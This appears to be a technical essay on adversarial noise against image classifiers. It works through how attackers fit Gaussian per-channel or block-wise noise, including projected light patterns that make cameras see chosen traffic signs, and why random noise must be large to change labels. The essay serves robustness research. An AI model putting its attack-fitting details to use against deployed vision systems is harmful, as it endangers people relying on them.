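The solution is to split δ into tint and grain, δ = μ + σz, and to draw z first, since its distribution does not depend on the parameters. Once z is known, δ is an ordinary function of μ and σ. Raising μ by a small amount raises δ by the same amount, and raising σ by that amount changes δ by z times as much. Mohamed and colleagues call the resulting gradient a pathwise gradient, and machine learning researchers mostly know the method as the reparameterisation trick.

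Let g_i be the slope of the gap with respect to value i of one channel. The chain rule then gives, for each draw,

slope for the channel mean μ = Σ g_i

slope for the grain σ = Σ g_i · z_i

and the optimiser averages both over the draws. For example, take a channel with only three pixels, where the slopes are −0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The slope for μ is −0.5, so a higher mean brings the attack closer to success. If z happens to be (0.5, −1, 2), the slope for σ is −0.7, which suggests that more grain would help too. But the opposite draw, (−0.5, 1, −2), is equally likely and gives +0.7.

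The slope for σ therefore averages to zero if the g_i are the same on every draw, as they are when the classifier responds linearly. On average, the logits move σ only when the response is nonlinear, but they give a clear slope for the means in either case. The σ term in the poster's objective pushes σ down at every step.

The poster doesn't describe this calculation. Man and colleagues say only that they used Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser, and that each iteration adjusts μ and σ to make the target class more likely. Since Adam needs gradients, they presumably used the reparameterisation trick or something equivalent. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) describe a very similar fit in full in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. They fit a Gaussian to a classifier in order to train the classifier against it, and send the gradient through μ + σz as above.

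According to *Malliavin Calculus as Stochastic Backpropogation* (2026), the pathwise method gives the least noisy gradient in most situations. Mohamed and colleagues are more cautious. The upper bound on its variance depends on how steeply the function can change, not on the number of parameters, so the score-function estimator can be less noisy for very steep functions. The score-function estimator doesn't differentiate the classifier. It weights the outcome of each draw by how much a change in the parameters would alter the probability of that draw, so it works with any outcome an attacker can observe, even a yes or no. The pathwise method requires a function without jumps, which is another reason to use a logit gap. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gap's gradient and has little need for the score-function estimator.

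Following gradients leads to a nearby minimum, which may not be the best one. Carlini and Wagner therefore started their search from several random points. In *GhostImage*, Man and colleagues fitted light patterns to make a blank scene look like a chosen traffic sign. Different random starting points gave similar patterns for the same sign, but the patterns fitted on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet looked more random. Bad minima are a minor problem when the noise has only three channel means to choose, because 21 levels per channel give 9,261 combinations, few enough to try them all.

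### What the tanh step does to the noise

The tanh step in the poster comes from Carlini and Wagner, who wrote the perturbed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. Clipping would also keep the values in range, but it can stall the search because small changes to a value well beyond the limit have no effect, which leaves the optimiser no gradient to bring it back.

The change of variable is harmless for a fixed perturbation, because the attacker ends up with one array of pixel values however the search found it. But random noise is applied before the tanh, which changes the noise's distribution.

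A bright value of 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.10. If we add Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to w, a draw one standard deviation above the mean raises the value to 0.96, but a draw one standard deviation below lowers it to 0.77. The noise at this pixel is asymmetric and has a negative mean, while at mid-grey the same settings give symmetrical noise. So the noise in pixel space is not Gaussian, and its distribution differs between pixels in the same channel, which contradicts the per-channel noise model.

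*From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (2020) gives Carlini and Wagner's attack as ½[tanh(arctanh(x) + δ) + 1]. The picture first goes through arctanh, the inverse of tanh, so the two functions cancel when δ is zero. The poster's formula has no arctanh. Even with the "+ 1" moved outside the tanh, it would map black to 0.5 and white to 0.88 in a picture scaled from 0 to 1, washing out the picture before any noise is added. Man and colleagues may have converted their pictures beforehand without mentioning it.

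Others have put a Gaussian inside a tanh on purpose. Dong and colleagues define their noise as ε · tanh(μ + σz), so that no value can change by more than ε. *NATTACK* (2019) fits a Gaussian for each picture, maps the draws to valid pictures with ½(tanh + 1), and then limits their distance from the original. Both methods use the tanh to turn the Gaussian into a more complicated distribution, and both apply the fitted noise only digitally. But if a projector's light produces Gaussian noise at the sensor, parameters fitted inside a tanh describe different noise, and an attacker would have to convert them before use. The poster doesn't mention a conversion for its projector demonstration.

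### Changes in GhostImage

*GhostImage* omits the tanh. It passes each draw through a model of the camera, which predicts how the scene dims and how the projected colours change before reaching the sensor. Man and colleagues fitted the colour part, a 3 × 3 matrix, to 100 pairs of projected and recorded colours. Because the gradient also passes through this model, the optimiser adapts the noise to the equipment. The fitted patterns were bluish, for example, because ghosts in that camera tend to be blue.

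They also gave the gap a floor:

max{−κ, max_{i≠t} E[Z_i(y)] − E[Z_t(y)]}

Here y is the picture as the camera would record it, and κ is a confidence margin. Widening the target's lead lowers this term until the lead reaches κ. After that, the term stays constant, and only shrinking the noise lowers the objective. If c is large enough, the fit therefore ends with a lead of about κ.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for most of their attacks, which is fine for a fixed perturbation but would be a poor choice for random noise. Suppose the gap is roughly Gaussian across draws, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A fit that stops at an average gap of 0 then fails on half of the draws. Raising κ to 0.5 lowers the failure rate to about 16%, and raising it to 1 lowers it to about 2%, but a larger κ requires stronger noise.

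#### Holding σ at the lowest possible level

The fit in *GhostImage* leaves σ at the equipment's lower limit, σ_l, and there is good reason to expect a free σ to end up there anyway. Dong and colleagues show that when a distribution may take any shape, the one with the highest expected loss shrinks to a single point, because an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. They wanted varied examples for training, so they added a reward for randomness to prevent the collapse. Per-channel noise is more restricted because it can only collapse to a flat tint, and some grain could be better than none where the classifier's response is suitably curved. But the poster's objective penalizes σ and sets no lower limit, so it doesn't guarantee noise that real equipment could produce. The poster doesn't report the fitted values, so it is unclear how much grain remained.

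Man and colleagues argue that success at σ_l is a lower bound, since an attacker with steadier equipment would do better. This holds if the attacker refits the noise, because they can always add grain back. It may not hold if the attacker keeps the same means and only reduces the grain, although it usually should if the tint alone already produces the target class.

#### From one mean to thousands

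With σ fixed, the single Gaussian that Man and colleagues rejected has only one parameter to fit, its mean. Changing the mean makes the image darker or brighter, moving it along a straight line through image space, so the attack can reach only classes whose regions lie along that line. A separate mean for each channel lets the image move in three dimensions, which is still very few compared with the 3,072 dimensions of the full space. Whether three are enough depends on the classifier and the target.

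A projector can also shine different colours on different parts of the picture. *GhostImage* therefore divides the noise into a grid of rectangular blocks. Every block has its own mean in each channel, and all blocks share the same σ:

| Grid | Means to fit |
|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 3 |
| 2 × 2 | 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 48 |
| 8 × 8 | 192 |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 |

The first row is per-channel noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, the last row gives every pixel value its own mean, so the attacker fully controls the pixels except for the unavoidable random noise. The grid moves in small steps from the first kind of attacker to the second.

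Man and colleagues fitted patterns that create a traffic sign in a blank scene. On one graphics processor, this took about 30 seconds per picture with a 2 × 2 grid and about 10 seconds with a 4 × 4 or finer grid. They attribute the faster fit to the finer grids' extra parameters, which make a solution easier to find.

#### A penalty on negative values

The penalty that Man and colleagues put in place of the norm discourages negative noise without forbidding it:

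R(δ) = e^{−α(δ − ω)} + e^{β(δ − ω)} − η, with ω = (ln α − ln β)/(α + β)

The first exponential grows quickly for negative δ and the second more slowly for positive δ, because α = 8 and β = 2. The constant η shifts the curve so that its minimum is 0. Setting the derivative of the printed formula to zero puts the minimum at δ = 2ω, which is 0.28 for these values, whereas Man and colleagues say that ω places it at δ = 0. The printed formula would therefore be lowest when every pixel is brightened by more than a quarter of the full range. Replacing δ − ω with δ + ω puts the minimum at zero as intended, so this is probably a sign error in the text.

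In the corrected form, the penalty is 2.71 for a value of −0.3 and 0.78 for +0.3. For −0.1 and +0.1 it is 0.17 and 0.11, so it is only mildly lopsided for weak noise. A negative mean is still possible if it improves the gap enough. Because Man and colleagues evaluate the penalty at the means, a block with a mean of zero incurs no penalty, even though half of its draws are negative and no projector could produce them.

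### Fitting to one picture or to many

Both objectives contain a single picture x, so as written they fit the noise parameters to one picture, although the poster's threat model requires parameters shared across pictures. For the digital test, Man and colleagues took ten pictures from each of ten classes and targeted all nine wrong labels for each picture. That makes 900 separate fits, each with six parameters. A shared fit would need only one set of parameters per target label, or ten sets in all.

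The poster doesn't give an objective for a shared fit, but the natural one averages the gap over a dataset of m pictures as well as over the draws:

size of the noise + c · (1/m) Σ_{k=1…m} E[max{−κ, max_{i≠t} Z_i(x_k + δ) − Z_t(x_k + δ)}]

The dataset should exclude pictures that already belong to the target class. The floor is inside the average here, so it applies to each picture and each draw separately. Without the floor, a few pictures on which the target leads by a wide margin could outweigh many on which the attack fails. At each step, the optimiser can use a small random batch of pictures and a few draws for each, instead of the whole dataset. Mohamed and colleagues call this doubly stochastic because the pictures and the draws are both random.

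Fitting one set of noise parameters to all the pictures can't give a lower average objective than fitting each picture separately, provided each separate fit finds its best parameters, because each could also choose the shared ones. The size of the gap depends on how similar the pictures are. For example, one green tint might make the classifier label most ships as frogs but not change its labels for cats. An attacker who knows the kind of object but not the exact picture can fit the noise only to pictures of that kind, such as many photographs of stop signs in different light.

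Dong and colleagues tried another compromise, a network that takes a picture and returns noise parameters for it. This avoids slowly fitting the parameters to each picture, but the attacker must see the picture first, which the poster's attacker cannot do.

#### Testing a shared fit on held-out pictures

To measure how well a shared fit works on unseen pictures, a researcher must fix all the parameters on one set of pictures and count successes on another, with new draws of noise. The test dataset in the poster's threat model can't serve both purposes. Although the classifier wasn't trained on its pictures, they no longer count as unseen once the attacker has fitted noise to them.

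Research on universal perturbations, where one fixed pattern has to work on many pictures, shows how to test whether a pattern works on new pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported the share of changed labels for both the pictures used to build a pattern and held-out pictures. A large gap would mean that the pattern depends on peculiarities of the pictures used to build it.

The number of images needed for such a fit depends on the method. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) trained a network to produce patterns against a CIFAR-10 classifier. The patterns fooled the classifier on 17.1% of held-out images when the network was trained on 50 images, five from each class, and on 80.2% when it was trained on a fifth of the training set. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found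 much less dependence on the number of images. With 100 images, newer methods achieved high success rates against an ImageNet classifier, both in untargeted attacks and in one that aimed at the label "grey owl".

All of these patterns have thousands of adjustable values, while per-channel noise has at most six. That leaves little room to overfit, so a modest number of varied pictures should be enough for fitting, and results on held-out pictures should be close to those on the fitting set. The greater risk is that results are poor on both sets, because six values may be too few to move very different pictures into the same class.

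## Why zero-mean noise must be large to change a label

Zero-mean noise adds only grain to an image, and that grain must be surprisingly strong to change a label. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the image's pixel values.

### Most random directions hardly affect the label

In the earlier example, the logits are 6.1 for "ship" and 5.8 for "truck", so "ship" leads by 0.3. The label changes once a perturbation removes this lead. In a linear classifier, the lead has a fixed slope with respect to each of the d = 3,072 values in the picture. Let g be the vector of these slopes. A perturbation δ then changes the lead by g · δ, the sum of the products g_i δ_i.

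The lead falls fastest if δ points in exactly the opposite direction to g. The distance from the picture to the decision boundary, which is also the length of the worst-case perturbation, is therefore

D = lead / ‖g‖₂

With ‖g‖₂ = 1.5, D = 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. Spread over 3,072 values, that is a root-mean-square change of less than one step out of 255.

A random perturbation is typically almost perpendicular to g. The 3,072 squared components of a random direction of length 1 add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/3,072. This is true in any coordinate system, including one with an axis along g. The component along g is therefore typically about 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018, so the angle with g is about 89°. Only about 1.8% of the perturbation's length affects the lead, so the perturbation has to be about √3,072 ≈ 55 times as long as the worst-case one to change the label. In the example,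 that is a length of 11 instead of 0.2.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that a perturbation in a random direction needs a length of the order of √d times D to change the label, where d is the number of input values and D is the distance to the nearest decision boundary. This holds for linear classifiers and for others whose boundaries are flat enough. The multiple varies a lot because some directions are much more nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary than others. For d = 3,072, half of all random directions require more than 82 times D, even if the perturbation may go either way along the line. The middle 90% require from about 28 to almost 900 times D.

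### The half-space formula

For Gaussian noise with the same σ at every value, we can calculate the error rate exactly. The component of the noise along g is Gaussian too, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has. The label changes if this component exceeds D in the harmful direction, so the error rate is Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. Solving for D gives

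D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate)

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to estimate the distance to a classifier's nearest error from its error rate on noisy pictures. The formula assumes that the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane. In the paper's example, a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the nearest error must be only 0.23 away. The noise, in 3,072 dimensions, typically has a length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. In three dimensions, noise with the same σ would typically have a length of 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error.

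| Error rate | σ needed | Typical length of the noise (d = 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.32 D | 18 D |
| 1% | 0.43 D | 24 D |
| 16% | 1.0 D | 55 D |
| 25% | 1.5 D | 82 D |
| 40% | 3.9 D | 219 D |

*Noise needed to cross one flat boundary at distance D.*

The last rows show how quickly the required noise grows. At a single flat boundary, zero-mean noise never reaches an error rate of 50%, because each draw δ is as likely as its opposite −δ, and at most one of the two can cross the boundary. An untargeted attacker can still exceed 50%, because several boundaries surround the picture and δ may cross one while −δ crosses another. A targeted attacker can't exceed 50% against a linear classifier, because every successful draw must cross the boundary between the true class and the target.

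The half-space formula doesn't depend on d, the number of values. With more pixels, the noise vector for a given σ gets longer, but it is just as likely to cross a boundary at a given distance. For an attacker who can add only a certain amount of noise to each pixel, the relevant comparison is therefore between σ and D. The factor of √d describes how inefficient noise is for its length, and doesn't mean that classifiers of larger images tolerate more noise per pixel.

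### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The half-space formula is exact only for flat boundaries, but a related result holds for any classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space has the smallest Gaussian-weighted boundary of all regions with a given Gaussian probability, just as a circle has the shortest perimeter of all plane shapes with a given area.

Suppose a classifier errs on some region of image space, and noise around a given picture lands there with probability p, where p is less than 50%. Now enlarge the region by adding every point within a distance r of it. If the original region is a half-space, the enlarged one has a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). Any other region with the same p gains at least as much. The enlarged region therefore contains at least half of the noisy pictures once r reaches −σΦ⁻¹(p). In other words,

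median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the same as the half-space formula. If a network gets 1% of noisy copies of a picture wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of those copies are within 0.23 of an error, however complicated the network's boundary is. Among all classifiers with the same error rate, one with a flat boundary has its errors farthest from the typical noisy copy. A classifier must therefore classify almost every noisy picture correctly before small perturbations of those pictures become harmless. Ford and colleagues calculate that, at σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for worst-case perturbations to be longer than 5.

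However, the inequality applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean picture. A classifier could be right about every point within 5.71 of the clean picture and wrong about every point beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are farther away than 5.71, so its error rate would be 1%. The typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean picture and only about 0.17 from an error, in line with the inequality. But the clean picture is 5.71 from the nearest error, 25 times the distance that the half-space formula predicts. The mathematics allows such a network, so experiments are needed to find out whether real networks have errors close to their clean pictures. The inequality also gives no minimum distance, because a thin spike of errors could come very close to the clean picture without noise often hitting it.

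Other theorems apply similar geometry to the distribution of the pictures themselves. They show that if the pictures of a class are spread out enough over image space, almost all of them must be close to an error. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested this premise by shrinking high-resolution pictures to a series of smaller sizes. They found that as the number of values in a picture grows, each class occupies an exponentially smaller part of the space. The highest density of pictures in a class therefore grows exponentially, and one of the best-known theorems, whose bound depends on that density, no longer guarantees anything. Adversarial perturbations still became easier to make at higher resolutions, and the study leaves open whether the reason is geometry or the design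 of the networks. These findings don't affect the inequality above, which assumes only that the noise is Gaussian.

### How closely networks follow the linear prediction

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used a gradient-based attack to look for the error nearest the clean picture. For most pictures, the distance to the error was close to the formula's prediction, both in networks with ordinary training and in networks trained on noisy pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. The attack didn't search beyond a distance of 1, so larger distances are missing from the comparison.

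The match is less exact for individual pictures. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same picture found an error at 0.024, where the label changed to "indri", a kind of lemur. If that boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would be classified as "indri".

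For one CIFAR-10 picture, the classifier labeled 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 "frog", and the attack found an image with that label at a distance of 0.159. Ford and colleagues give the predicted distance as 0.081, but their formula yields about 0.115 for an error rate of 0.21%. A prediction of 0.081 would fit an error rate of 2.1%, so a decimal point may be misplaced. The attack's distance was about 1.4 or 2 times the prediction, depending on which prediction is right. An attack can only give an upper limit on the true distance, so the discrepancy could come from the attack as much as from the formula.

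In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi predicted from D how much noise a network tolerates. They fitted a single constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, then used it unchanged for VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network. With this constant, they accurately predicted how strong several kinds of uniform noise had to be to change the label on 1.5% of draws. For noise drawn uniformly from a ball, their estimate comes to 0.51√d times D, close to the half-space formula's 0.46√d.

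A less favourable comparison comes from Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They proved that noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R crosses a flat boundary at distance D with a probability of at most

½ · (1 − D²/R²)^(d/2)

In d = 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation of length R = 10D has at most about a one in ten million chance of crossing a flat boundary at distance D. Researchers found an adversarial perturbation for each picture and drew 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long. For CIFAR-10 networks that distinguish two classes, 41% of the test pictures were misclassified under at least one of the 2,000 draws. If the boundary were flat and at the measured distance, that share would be at most 0.02%.

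One possible explanation is that their attack didn't find the shortest perturbations. With a flat boundary, 2,000 draws would probably include an error once the noise was about 17 times as long as D. The attack's perturbations would then have to be about 1.7 times too long on many pictures, which is plausible for a simple gradient attack. This explanation is less plausible for two ImageNet networks, where noise at ten times the measured length caused errors on 2.5% and 1.4% of pictures. Those pictures have 150,528 values, so on a flat boundary the noise would have to be about 118 times as long as D. The attack's perturbations would then have to be 12 times too long on those few pictures, so it is more likely that some of the boundaries there are not flat.

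Even so, Sutton and colleagues confirm that random noise must be large to change a label. At twice the length of the adversarial perturbation, at least one of the 2,000 draws caused an error on only 0.17% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. At ten times the length, 57% of pictures in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing with 784 values each, had at least one error. Errors were much rarer on ImageNet. The √d result predicts a difference in this direction, although the networks and tasks differ too.

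Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the gap between random and worst-case perturbations disappears. If the typical picture gets closer to the boundary as d grows, random noise keeps causing errors at a constant rate. The gap therefore depends on a margin between the pictures and the boundary, which a useful classifier needs anyway.

### Noise of different strength in each channel

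So far, σ has been the same in all three channels. An attacker who knows the classifier could put more of the noise where it does the most damage. Franceschi and colleagues proved a theorem that shows how much this can gain. It covers zero-mean Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, a table that contains the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair of values. They scale Σ so that its diagonal adds up to 1, which gives the noise a root-mean-square length of 1, and ask how far the noise must then be stretched to change the label on a share q of draws. If L is the resulting length, then for a linear classifier and q below one third,

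ζ₁ · ‖g‖₂ / ‖√Σ g‖₂ ≤ L/D ≤ ζ₂ · ‖g‖₂ / ‖√Σ g‖₂

where ζ₁ = 1/√(2 ln(1/q)) and ζ₂ = 1/√(1 − √(3q)). The fraction compares the length of g with its length after each direction has been weighted by the strength of the noise there. It is small if the noise is strongest in the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive.

For noise of equal strength everywhere, the fraction is √d. With q = 1%, ζ₁ is 0.33 and ζ₂ is 1.10, so the theorem puts L between 18 and 61 times D. For a linear classifier, the exact multiple of the fraction is 1/|Φ⁻¹(q)| = 0.43, so L is 24 times D, as in the table above. The theorem's constants are looser, but a version of it also holds for boundaries that are only approximately flat.

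Per-channel noise is a simple case, because Σ has σ_R² at every red position on its diagonal, σ_G² at every green one, σ_B² at every blue one, and zeros elsewhere. Let a_R, a_G and a_B be the shares of the squared slopes in g that belong to each channel, so that they add up to 1. For a 32 × 32 picture, the fraction becomes

√[ 1,024 · (σ_R² + σ_G² + σ_B²) / (a_R σ_R² + a_G σ_G² + a_B σ_B²) ]

If the three σ are equal, this is √3,072 = 55.4 whatever the shares are. If all the noise is in the green channel, it is 32/√a_G. With the total variance fixed, an attacker does best by putting all the noise in the channel with the largest share. Even then, it can't fall below 32, which is 55.4/√3. The attacker can therefore shorten the noise by a factor of at most √3 ≈ 1.73, and can reach that limit only if the classifier ignores the other two channels completely.

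A real classifier probably uses all three channels. If green has half of the squared slopes, putting all the noise there reduces the factor from 55 to 45, or by 18%. If the shares are equal, it makes no difference how the attacker divides the noise. Confining the noise to a channel with a share of 0.2 would raise the factor to 72. The slopes of a deep network also differ from picture to picture, so the best channel may differ too.

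Choosing the variances gains so little because the noise is still independent from pixel to pixel, so even noise in a single channel is spread over 1,024 directions. Under the theorem, noise can be much more efficient if the pixels vary together, and the fraction reaches 1 when all the noise lies along g. But an attacker who controls only the three channels' standard deviations can't make the pixels vary together.

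Franceschi and colleagues also tested their theorem with even more uneven noise, added only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet pictures. They measured how large the noise had to be before 15% of draws changed VGG-19's label. The theorem predicts a size between ½√d and 2√d times D if the classifier's slopes are unrelated to the white pixels. Most results were roughly in this range, but pictures with many white pixels often required larger noise. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels are often part of the background, which would make the boundary's direction depend on where they are. The same could happen with colour channels if a classifier relies on one much more than the others.

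### How flat the decision boundary has to be

All of these predictions except the isoperimetric inequality assume that the decision boundary is nearly flat. It has to be flat over a long distance, because the noise moves the picture sideways by about 55 times the distance D to the boundary. Suppose the boundary curves with radius ρ in every direction. Over a sideways distance t, it departs from its tangent plane by about t²/(2ρ). For t = √d · D, this departure equals D when ρ = dD/2, or about 1,500 times the distance to the boundary. A boundary with this radius would look flat at the scale of worst-case perturbations, but its curvature would greatly change the effect of noise.

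The effect of random noise depends more on the decision boundary's average curvature over all directions than on its curvature in any one direction. The noise moves the picture a little in every direction at once, so where the boundary bends towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others, the effects mostly cancel.

Franceschi and colleagues' assumption allows the boundary to bend somewhat. Within a distance of the picture equal to the length of the noise, the boundary must lie between two planes parallel to its tangent plane, at distances of (1 − γ)D and (1 + γ)D from the picture. The theorem's limits then widen by the same factors, and its constants become slightly looser.

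Fawzi and colleagues instead limit how sharply the boundary may curve at any point. For a single random direction, with d = 3,072 and a guarantee that holds with 80% probability, the radius of curvature must be at least about 17 million times D. They don't show that real networks meet this condition. The curvature they estimated from plane sections through the boundary was small enough only for perturbations sought within a random subspace of somewhat higher dimension, such as d/1,000. The condition is sufficient but far stricter than necessary, so the experiments are better evidence for the √d result than the theorem is.

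Direct measurements support the assumption for most directions. Fawzi and colleagues found that the plane sections were nearly straight except where the boundaries between different pairs of classes meet. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* measured the curvature of two CIFAR-10 networks' decision boundaries near 1,000 pictures and found it close to zero in the large majority of directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates, using a formula that gives the right answer for simple surfaces of known curvature. Its measurements on CIFAR-10 still show little curvature in random directions and notably more in adversarial ones.

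However, the average curvature isn't exactly zero. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* reports that it tends to be negative near natural pictures, which under the formula used there means that the boundary bends towards the picture. Noise should therefore cross this boundary somewhat more easily than a flat one, which fits the excess of errors that Sutton and colleagues found. The 2026 measurements also show a negative average for networks with ordinary training, but the 2026 paper's explanation of the sign is ambiguous, so these measurements are weaker evidence about which way the boundary bends.

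The assumption fails most clearly for a handwritten-digit network that Ford and colleagues examined. The network was adversarially trained and resisted small perturbations well, but under noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was only 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to threshold each pixel to black or white. A small change rarely moves a pixel across the threshold, but strong noise moves many across at once. For this network, the distance to the nearest error is therefore a poor guide to how much noise it tolerates.

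In ordinary networks, the decision boundary curves in only a few directions, which are largely the same for different pictures. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* identifies 200 of these directions from 100 training pictures. The networks were much more sensitive to noise within these directions than to noise outside them. Independent per-channel noise has only about 6% of its squared length in these directions, roughly what we would expect from 200 directions out of 3,072, while adversarial perturbations have about 40%.

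## How often ordinary random noise causes errors

Unfitted noise also changes a classifier's labels if it is strong enough. A high success rate for fitted noise therefore means little until we know how often unfitted noise of the same strength causes errors in the same classifier on the same pictures. Networks from before 2018 made many errors under moderate noise. Current models make far fewer on large photographs, so old error rates are a poor control for an attack on a new model.

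### People and networks on noisy pictures

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested how well five people and three well-known ImageNet networks could sort grey photographs into 16 categories, such as "dog" and "bottle". Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The researchers reduced each photograph's contrast to 30% and then added noise drawn uniformly between −w and w, for eight values of w. At each noise level, each person saw 160 pictures for a fifth of a second each, and each network classified 1,120.

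| | No noise | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |

*Accuracy on grey photographs at 30% contrast.*

Uniform noise with w = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or about 0.058. The photographs had lost most of their contrast, so this noise was as strong relative to the picture as noise with a standard deviation of 0.19 would be at full contrast. The same noise would probably cause fewer errors on ordinary photographs.

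At w = 0.35, people were still right about 46% of the time, while the networks did no better than guessing. AlexNet labelled 92% of the pictures "bottle", GoogLeNet labelled 86% "bottle", and VGG-16 labelled 62.5% "dog". A linear classifier would give any one wrong label on at most half of the noise draws, so AlexNet and GoogLeNet were far from linear at this noise level.

An attacker who wants AlexNet to classify an image as a bottle would therefore need only strong, unfitted noise. To show that fitting helps a targeted attack, researchers have to count how often unfitted noise produces the same target label. They also need to test several targets, because a single target could happen to be the class that the network predicts most often under noise.

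In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) compared 15 people recruited online with three networks on 100 colour photographs of ten dog breeds. They added Gaussian noise with σ from 40 to 200 on a 0–255 scale, and gave people unlimited time. People were much more accurate than the networks, even after Dodge and Karam trained the networks further on noisy photographs. Without that training, the networks again put most of the noisiest photographs into one or two classes.

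The accuracies in this study are probably too high. Each picture appeared first with the strongest noise, and a correct answer at any level also counted as correct at every weaker level. Someone who guessed every time would have five chances by the weakest level and score 41% there instead of 10%. The comparison with the networks is still fair, because Dodge and Karam tested them in the same way.

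By 2021 the gap between people and models had mostly closed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, some with added noise. The best models did better than people on most of the sets. More training data made the biggest difference. Some models learned from hundreds of millions of pictures instead of about one million. People again saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time.

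### The noise categories of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark ImageNet-C became the standard test of how well classifiers handle damaged images. It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, at five levels of severity. Three of the 15 are noise: Gaussian noise; shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of photons at a sensor; and impulse noise, which turns scattered values black or white.

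Ford and colleagues ran the benchmark on Inception v3, an ImageNet network from 2015. Its accuracy, averaged over the five severities, was 40.3% under Gaussian noise, 38.7% under shot noise and 38.0% under impulse noise, compared with 68.6% under changes in brightness.

These figures are for noise that Ford and colleagues added in the computer's memory. On the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy pictures as compressed JPEGs, the three accuracies were 36.6%, 34.3% and 34.7%. The difference was much larger for a version of the network trained on noisy pictures. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% in memory and 10% on the JPEG files, although the two sets of pictures look almost the same to people. A comparison of fitted and unfitted noise could therefore be badly misleading if only one of them is compressed.

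Recent vision models do well on the benchmark as a whole. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper that introduced the model of that name, gives the model a score of 19.6, where lower is better, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, another recent model. These are presumably the benchmark's usual scores, which express a model's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's. If so, DINOv3 makes about a fifth as many errors as AlexNet. The score combines noise with blur, fog and other damage, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement applies to noise.

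*SwordBench* (2026) separately tests the effects of 19 kinds of image damage on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Gaussian noise noticeably lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. Only these two kinds of damage lowered accuracy consistently across different versions of the model. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because damage that strong often hides the object. Errors at that level are weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier, since a person might not recognise the object either.

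### Vision-language models and robots

A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about a picture. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine such models with openly available weights on 869 multiple-choice questions. The models have 4 to 30 billion parameters and answer 85% to 91% of the questions correctly without noise. The tests used Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.02, 0.06 or 0.10.

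With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02, average accuracy rose by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. For the stronger levels, Saxena and colleagues list the five most harmful alterations for each model. Gaussian noise isn't among them, so it did no more harm than the fifth alteration on each list. This means no model lost more than 7.3 points at σ = 0.06 or 12.7 points at σ = 0.10. Qwen3-VL-30B, the most accurate of the nine models, lost at most 5.7 points at σ = 0.10.

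Shot noise did more harm. At the highest level, Gemma 3 lost 12.9 points, the InternVL3.5 models 12.4, the Molmo2 models 5.6 and the Qwen3-VL models 5.1. But this noise was probably also much stronger. Its highest level used a setting of 5, which usually means that a white pixel receives five photons on average. The standard deviation at mid-grey is then √(0.5/5) = 0.32, three times that of the strongest Gaussian noise.

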